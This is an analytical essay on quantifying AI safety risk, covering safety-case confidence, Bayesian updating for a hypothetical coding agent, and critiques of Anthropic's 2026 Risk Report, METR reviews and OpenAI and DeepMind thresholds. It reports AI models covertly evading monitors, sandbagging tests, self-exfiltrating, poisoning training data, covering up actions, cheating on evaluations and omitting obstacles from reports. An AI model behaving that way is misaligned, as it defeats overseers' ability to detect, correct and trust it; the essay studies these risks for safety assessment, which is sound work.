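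These scales also can't distinguish between rare failure rates. The IPCC's lowest band covers everything from 0 to 1 percent, so it includes every failure rate per task in the coding agent's table. Yearly chances fit the scales better, but the experts' estimates of sabotage would still range from "exceptionally unlikely" to "about as likely as not". If the company uses words, it should put the numbers next to them.

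### Confidence in the argument

Since the reasoning behind a probability may be flawed, some authors also state their confidence in it. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that calls further increases in extreme heat "virtually certain" and expresses "high confidence" in that judgment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, the forecaster can claim 95 percent confidence, a figure that describes the forecasting method.

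*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how to write a safety case by dividing a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. When a decision needs a failure rate, the paper recommends stating the rate in the claim. For example, the company's main claim might be that other severe failures happen in at most 1 task in 10,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what was measured from what it means. In the Second World War, American planes returned from combat with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Similarly, the company has measured only that reviewers found no other severe failure in 30,000 tests. To conclude anything about the failure rate, it has to assume that the tests resembled real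 work and that reviewers would have recognised a failure.

Assurance 2.0 records the conditions that a step in an argument depends on in a side-claim next to that step. An argument that handles hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the analysts found every hazard. The company can't support that claim for a general-purpose agent, so its argument should include a separate branch for classes of failure that aren't listed.

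To judge how much the evidence adds, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. I. J. Good used this ratio in wartime codebreaking:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Here $E$ is the clean test record and $C$ is the claim. Suppose the alternative to a safe agent is one that fails severely in 1 task out of 5,000. That agent would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing all 30,000 tests, whereas a safe agent would nearly always pass, so the ratio is about 400. The ratio would fall to 1 if the unsafe agent recognised the tests and behaved well in them.

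Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the assurance case. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Authors can leave minor doubts unresolved if they show that these pose little risk even when added together. This standard is hard to meet for AI, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reported that assurance cases were already floundering on autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts resolved doubts, such as seven out of eight. The score ignores how serious the unresolved doubt is, and a team that searched less carefully might find only three doubts, resolve them all and report a perfect score.

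Calculating a probability for the whole argument is harder. Barrett, Fox and colleagues multiplied confidence in the parts of a small argument about cyberattacks, and found that 95 percent confidence overall required 99.3 percent confidence in each of seven parts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplication in general, because the right calculation depends on why the argument has several parts. The table gives their results for three parts with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

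| How the three parts relate | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are linked | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

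The third row uses their conditional figures of 89 and 95 percent for the second and third parts. A company that reports only "99.7 percent confident" leaves out the assumption behind that figure, so it should also publish the parts and how they relate.

An explicit argument lets outsiders find mistakes. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want). One premise was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They disputed this premise by citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They could not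 check some other points because the case did not define "severe harm". They recommend that a safety case also state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a case for a coding agent at an invented robotics company. They ask whoever decides on release to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They gave no confidence figures because the case was too immature. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of release. In older industries, developers keep the case up to date until they retire the system, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

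### Updating after a surprise

The company can also commit in advance to a rule for updating its estimate. Suppose it expects to discover a class of severe failure missing from its list about once every 24 months. It describes its belief about the monthly rate with a gamma distribution, which covers only quantities that can't be negative. A shape $a$ of 0.5 and a rate $b$ of 12 months give a mean of $a/b$, or 1/24 a month. This distribution carries about as much weight as half a discovery in 12 months of observation.

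If surprises arrive independently and $k$ of them occur in $t$ months, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution with the average

$$\frac{a+k}{b+t}$$

Two surprises in six months give an estimated rate of 2.5/18 per month, or about one every seven months. Six months without a surprise would have given 0.5/18, or one every 36 months. The estimated chance of at least one surprise in the next six months rises from 18 percent before the two surprises to 51 percent after them. The company's central 90 percent interval for the rate ran from one surprise in about 500 years to one in six months before the two surprises, and runs from one in 31 months to one in three months afterwards.

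The average alone would not have told the insurer how much the company would change its estimate after surprises. With a shape of 5 and a rate of 120 months, the starting average is still one surprise in 24 months, but two surprises in six months would raise it only to one in 18. The company has to publish both the shape and the rate before any surprise occurs, because if it chose them afterwards, it could pick values that keep the average almost unchanged by the surprises.

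Under the company's starting belief, two or more surprises in six months had only about a 5 percent chance, so staff should also ask whether the rule's assumptions are wrong. For instance, one bad update may have caused both failures. Staff should record how hard they searched, because twice as much monitoring will find more new classes of failure even if the agent hasn't changed. Repairing the two failures doesn't justify returning to the old estimate, which concerned classes that nobody had found yet.

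### The finished statement

The statement covers one version of the agent for six months, on the company's own servers, at a million tasks a month. It lapses if the company changes the model or its permissions. A short period makes the claim easier to defend. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, regulators of a new airliner need assurance only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, and experience with those aircraft then supports the claim for the next period.

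"Severe" means that a failure costs a customer more than 10,000 dollars or that nobody can undo it.

| Failure class | Estimate, in dollars a month | Range or limit, in dollars a month | Source of the range or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data destruction | 200,000 | 180,000 to 230,000 | A year of logs with 240 cases, 95 percent confidence |
| Credential leak | 500,000 | 260,000 to 870,000 | A year of logs with 12 cases, 95 percent confidence |
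| Deliberate sabotage | 40,000 | 4,000 to 800,000 | Lowest and highest expert estimates, at 20 million dollars an act |
| Unlisted classes | 16,000 | at most 5 million | 30,000 clean tests, 95 percent confidence, at 50,000 dollars a failure |

The estimates add up to about 760,000 dollars a month. The limits should not be added, because they come from different kinds of evidence. The estimate for unlisted classes of failure, about 16,000 dollars a month, assumes that one new class appears every 24 months and causes 7.8 failures, at 50,000 dollars each, before staff stop the agent. It leaves out any class that nobody notices. The company believes this estimate, but its tests rule out only harm above 5 million dollars.

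| Assumption | What would show it false | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks resemble real tasks | A sample of real tasks includes a kind that no test covered | Tests that kind and recalculates the limit |
| Reviewers recognised every severe failure in the tests | A second team finds one that they passed | Raises the limit to nearly 8 million dollars |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and in use | Monitors flag it more often on real tasks | Withdraws the limit and cuts traffic to 1 percent |
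| Monitoring notices nine severe failures in ten | It misses 17 or more of 100 planted ones | Recalculates the failures before a halt |
| An unlisted severe failure costs 50,000 dollars on average | One costs more than 1 million | Recalculates with a heavier tail |
| Staff can stop the agent within two days | A drill takes longer | Cuts traffic until a drill succeeds |
| New severe classes appear about once in 24 months | Two appear in six months | Applies the update rule and looks for a shared cause |

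The company halts the agent as soon as reviewers confirm one act of sabotage, or one severe failure that fits no listed class. The agent stays off until staff have found the cause and the risk owner has signed a new statement. The original statement defines "severe" beforehand because a one-week halt would cost about 470,000 dollars in earnings, which may tempt managers to decide that a failure was not severe.

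After the two surprises, the estimate for unlisted classes rises from $16,000 to about $54,000 a month, and each new class gets its own row.

### What an outsider can validate

There are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not settle what standard of validation would be enough, but they proposed several partial checks.

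The insurer can check the estimate by varying the inputs and seeing how much the result changes. If data destruction cost 50 percent more, the coding agent's total would rise by 100,000 dollars a month. Moving the sabotage rate from the lowest expert estimate to the highest adds about 800,000 dollars, so the insurer should question the sabotage rate first. The insurer can also test parts of the risk model by comparing the two measured rows with next quarter's logs, planting failures of its own, and timing how long a shutdown takes. Jackson and colleagues suggest controlled trials for some steps, such as measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

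Participants found it more practical to track assumptions, with the evidence for each and a level of confidence. They generally agreed that updating on a fixed calendar is not enough, and that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, should prompt an update. They also warned that a risk model covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk. The company's figure of 760,000 dollars could be too low for that reason.

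Publishing the full statement could help attackers, because it describes gaps in the safeguards. Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also thought that organisations should not audit developers to whom they sell services.

### False precision and vagueness

Confidence figures, like other numbers, can make guesses look like measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Before the *Challenger* accident, managers relied on their own figure although engineers worried that rubber seals would fail in the cold.

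Vague words have also contributed to disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failure of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba partly to American officials interpreting the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

A vague estimate is harder to correct than a falsely precise one. The Shuttle's record showed that the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong, but if they had called an accident "very unlikely", they could have defended that afterwards by saying that very unlikely things sometimes happen. Still, a false number can do harm before there is evidence against it. The company can reduce this risk by rounding its figures, giving a range with each one, and listing the concerns it has no number for. An engineer's worry about cold seals on the Shuttle would have belonged on such a list.

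Some risks may not fit any of these forms. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that nobody can foresee all the uses of general-purpose AI or who will be exposed to them, so part of the uncertainty can't be meaningfully quantified. If customers start using the agent for something the company never considered, such as controlling machinery, the company should add a row marked "no estimate" and block that use until it has been tested.

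## How do today's AI risk reports treat failures nobody has observed?

The coding agent's statement has a row for failures that nobody has listed. Anthropic has published a similar breakdown for its own models. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment section, the most formal of the three, Anthropic writes the risk as a sum and rates the terms. That section covers the models that existed on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally and considers slightly more capable overall.

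### The sum and its ratings

The danger in question is a model with powerful access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, that uses its access to interfere with systems or decisions and so makes a much larger harm more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

1. The model holds back effort on safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
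3. It plants hidden weaknesses in code that would help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data used to train later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and runs on its own.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The total is the expected catastrophic harm that gets past the safeguards:

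$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The term $R_{\text{listed}}$ covers misalignment that arises on its own during training and does harm through one of the eight pathways. $R_{\text{unlisted}}$ covers misalignment that arises the same way but does harm through a different pathway. $R_{\text{engineered}}$ covers misalignment that a person or an AI system builds in on purpose.

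Anthropic then divides the listed part by what it knows:

$$R_{\text{listed}} = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}$$

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The other two terms cover unknown misalignment that is severe, meaning it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. One covers pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of inputs. The other covers context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in circumstances so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it.

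If the coding agent planted a flaw in 1 task out of 1,000, it would have done so about 30 times in the 30,000 test tasks. If it planted flaws only when working on a bank's payment system, and such work made up 1 task in 100,000, the tests would have had only a 26 percent chance of including even one such task.

Each of the three terms is a product:

$$R_j = P_j \times H_j \times U_j$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, $H_j$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_j$ is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The table gives Anthropic's ratings.

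| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Rated with probability | Low |

Anthropic also rates $R_{\text{unlisted}}$ and $R_{\text{engineered}}$ as low, without splitting either into factors. For $R_{\text{engineered}}$, it argues that a capable backdoor is hard to insert without detection and that few people would have a motive to insert one.

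In the terms used for the coding agent, known misalignment is a listed class with observed cases, the two unknown kinds are unobserved classes, and $R_{\text{unlisted}}$ is the blank row. Anthropic's equations therefore include a term for every kind of unseen failure. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the equations accounting identities, which are true whatever the risk is and contain terms nobody knows how to measure.

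The equations are still useful for finding which judgment matters most. Suppose known misalignment is certain to exist, would cause $100 million of harm, and gets past the safeguards a tenth of the time. It then adds $10 million to the total. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and the safeguards miss 30 percent of its harm. It adds $3 million if that harm is $10 billion, but $300 million if it is $1 trillion. Which term is largest could therefore depend on the size of the harm from pervasive misalignment, the one factor Anthropic doesn't rate, presumably because it treats severe misalignment as catastrophic by definition.

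### Could a model hide its misbehaviour?

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to check and restrain them. A clean record is good evidence that a model is not severely misaligned if the model lacks this ability, but very weak evidence otherwise.

Suppose that before any checks, a model has a 10 percent chance of being pervasively misaligned. A misaligned model that cannot hide its misalignment has a 2 percent chance of passing every check, and one that can hide it always passes. The model then passes every check.

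| Chance that a misaligned model could hide | Chance that this model is misaligned, after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.4% |

A modest chance that a model can hide failures from the checks raises the final risk estimate tenfold, and more checks of the same kind barely lower it. If that chance is 20 percent, even checks that caught every model unable to hide its failures would lower the estimate only from 2.3 to 2.2 percent.

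Anthropic's evidence for the claim is that its models did poorly on tests of four skills: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into words offers some reassurance, since it does not rely on what the model writes.

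METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had raised the problem in March, when it examined Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much the company's alignment tests could detect when models may know they are being tested. The claim may also become weaker with each new generation of models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising tests. Those are another company's models, but Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Model 2 don't show whether its own next model will have improved in the same way.

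A model can also avoid detection without covert skills if nobody checks what it does. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went unnoticed for months although the models left full transcripts. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

### Would safeguards stop an attempt?

Anthropic gives a four-step argument that its safeguards would probably work against most harm that staff could reverse. A misaligned model would have to try many times to do serious harm. Many of those attempts would happen where monitors operate. Monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then stop the harm.

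If each step is 90 percent likely given the steps before it, the whole chain holds 66 percent of the time. About a third of the harm would still get through, which is hard to call low. For only a tenth to get through, each step would have to be about 97 percent likely. Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so readers can't tell which of these cases it has in mind.

thezvi doubts the step about noticing. Anthropic already sees some misbehaviour from its models and tolerates it, so a dangerous attempt might look like one more case of a model trying too hard to finish its task. The argument from repeated attempts is also weaker for harm that nobody can reverse, because a model that copies itself out of the company has to succeed only once. Anthropic argues that staff would probably catch such an escape, or a rogue copy inside the company, before it caused a catastrophe. thezvi is not convinced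 that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that the escape of a model like Model 2 would do little damage.

For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and it relies more on its view that such misalignment is very unlikely. Even "somewhat likely" may be too optimistic. The factor $U_j$ has to describe the safeguards when a model misbehaves across a broad range of inputs and training, testing and monitoring have all failed to reveal it. The monitors are then less likely than usual to stop the harm, so estimating $U_j$ from their usual performance makes the product too small.

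### Earlier models as evidence

Anthropic rates unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", based on four reasons taken together. Each reason alone supports only a weaker rating, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

- Anthropic trained earlier models in similar ways and found no such misalignment in them.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to notice.
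- A model is unlikely to behave well throughout training and then badly in use.
- Anthropic's alignment tests would probably have revealed the problem.

Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reason cuts the odds to a third. Four independent reasons cut the odds 81-fold, which leaves a chance of 0.3 percent. But all four depend on misalignment leaving visible traces, so they may not be independent. If they amount to a single reason, the chance is still about 8 percent.

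The record of earlier models is also short. Even if Anthropic had studied 30 models closely and found nothing, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of models with this problem would be about 10 percent. That calculation treats the next model as a random draw from the same population, but new models are usually more capable than all the earlier ones. According to thezvi, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases. Anthropic describes Model 2 as a smaller step, but it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

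A model can behave much worse than its predecessor, even when the same company trained both. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted far more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had tested. This misbehaviour was visible, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment.

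The experiments with deliberately misaligned models have a similar weakness. They show that the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create are easy to see, but misalignment that arises by accident might be different. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

Anthropic reasonably argues that a model very like its predecessor will probably behave like it. thezvi accepts most of this argument but thinks Anthropic relies on it too heavily. Anthropic's earliest published assessment, a pilot report from the summer of 2025, also used this argument. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the report, it covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope.

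### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic's seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic supports this by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and has a strong case against each of the eight pathways. The rating of $R_{\text{unlisted}}$ is therefore based on how hard people looked, and the assessment doesn't estimate what they missed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February already listed the same eight pathways as the later report, followed by a short section on "other pathways". Between the two reports, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while they believed they were in a simulation, which none of the eight pathways describes. The break-ins show that the company's models can misbehave, with real victims, in ways its analysts had not written down, though Anthropic could fairly reply that the list is for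 routes to catastrophe and that the break-ins did limited damage.

thezvi makes two further objections. The eight cases would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if they worked like a held-out test set, meaning examples that the designers had not seen when they built their defences. Anthropic knew the pathways when it designed its safeguards, so success against them is a poor guide to how the safeguards would do against a surprise. thezvi also finds that Anthropic often takes the clearest form of a danger, argues that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely. A model that openly schemes to undermine safety research may well be improbable, for example, but a model that is simply less motivated to do that research could have some of the same effects.

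A company could test its list of failure classes against failures discovered later. The coding agent's assessors might freeze their list in January, then check whether each severe failure discovered between then and June fits one of the classes. If eight of ten fit, the list is useful, but roughly a fifth of new severe failures will fall outside it. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and catastrophes would not be among them, but the result would still be better evidence than the assessors' confidence.

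Anthropic's definitions also affect which failures count as unlisted. In February its sabotage category included "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". thezvi reads the August definition of misalignment as excluding honest mistakes and sloppy code. If an agent carelessly started a hundred copies of itself and they damaged a training run, the first error would now fall outside the sum, although the result could be as bad as sabotage. Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about focusing on it alone. Cyberattacks are not one of the three main dangers.

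### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", one step higher. Anthropic thought its evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, and its individual claims pointed to a very low risk from the eight pathways. It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of its own assessment.

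This is a reasonable way to respond to surprises. The incidents in its cybersecurity tests did not disprove any single claim, but they made it more likely that the assessment as a whole had a flaw. The same calculation that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments applies here. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the assessment is sound and 1 in 100 if it is not. Raising the chance of a flaw from 1 percent to 10 percent then raises the total risk from about 2 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, even though no step in the argument has changed.

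thezvi agrees with the higher rating and notes that Anthropic's own arithmetic requires it. A sum of harms cannot be smaller than its largest term. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the total had to be at least low even if the risk from the eight pathways was zero. The rating for unlisted pathways leads to the same result. The February assessment was organised differently. It argued from prior experience, alignment tests, the model's inability to undermine those tests, and its limited abilities, and then rated each pathway.

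The two ratings also describe different models. The February rating was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6. In its April update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively covered up what they did. Anthropic still thought the model had no dangerous coherent goals. The August category also seems to leave out honest mistakes, so a like-for-like comparison might show an increase of more than one step.

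Anthropic also had Mythos 5 read internal documents and judge whether the August report was honest. According to a Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model wrote that the report was mostly candid but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also wrote that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model's review of a report about its own misalignment is weak evidence of safety, because a misaligned model could write a plausible review to appear safe. The specific criticisms are more useful, because people with access to the same documents can check them.

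### METR's reviews

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi. METR has reviewed parts of it anyway, as it did with the February report.

In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research "very low", partly based on a survey of staff who used the model. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this rating. The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse and framed in a way that could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility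 that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

A single answer can matter in a small survey. If 20 people answer and none thinks the model could do the job, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of staff who think it could is about 14 percent. If one of the 20 had not answered but would have said yes, counting that yes would put the bound at 22 percent. The survey measures what staff believe, which may differ from what the model can do.

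METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report: its own later tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic prepared changes to the section, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the revised text, again found the conclusion inadequately supported. Because METR and Anthropic gave the same rating, someone who looked only at the rating would have missed the problem. The flaw would have mattered with the next model, when the same kind of survey might have produced the same reassuring result.

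Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but none to the conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

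Reviewers with so little access can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but not whether that evidence is complete. METR had much better access for its review of the August section on automated research, including extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which METR could hardly have discovered from that report alone.

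Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because he said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would make the danger worse. Five days later, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

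McCandlish's reason for redacting may be sound, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell AI models and accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses thresholds instead of a sum. Its latest system card, which thezvi quotes, rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. These ratings describe what a model can do before safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the harm that remains after them, so the different labels don't imply that OpenAI's models are more dangerous.

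When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards, and it reports that the safeguards for these models are its strongest yet. A failure in a field without a threshold cannot trigger that response. The system card also reports alignment tests, in which both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. thezvi thinks similar scores mean that alignment is falling behind, because people are giving the models harder tasks and the tests are becoming more misleading.

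OpenAI has described the failures it has seen more precisely than Anthropic, whose table gives only the word "high" where OpenAI gives a rate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model redo real coding tasks from its staff's use of an earlier model. Transformer reports that in 0.251 percent of the tasks, or about 1 in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or inventing research results. At the coding agent's volume, that rate would mean about 2,500 such tasks a month.

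A rate measured for known failures doesn't apply to unknown ones. OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 54,000 tasks of this kind. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000, or about 56 times a month for the coding agent.

Known misbehaviour can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable, and thresholds depend on those measurements. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, so a company that set a safety margin by such a measure would not know whether it had any margin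 left.

Google DeepMind also relies on thresholds, but its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro treats unseen failures more like Anthropic does. It argues that the model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, which resembles Anthropic's claim that its models cannot hide. This argument covers even schemes nobody has thought of, as long as they all require those abilities. But outside reviewers disputed the premise about stealth, and the case had little other support. Anthropic, by contrast, has separate terms for safeguards and for unlisted pathways, though both depend partly on the claim that its models cannot hide.

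The reports are hard to compare because each company chose its own question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the same risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The risk was that AI agents working inside a company would start running without its control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.
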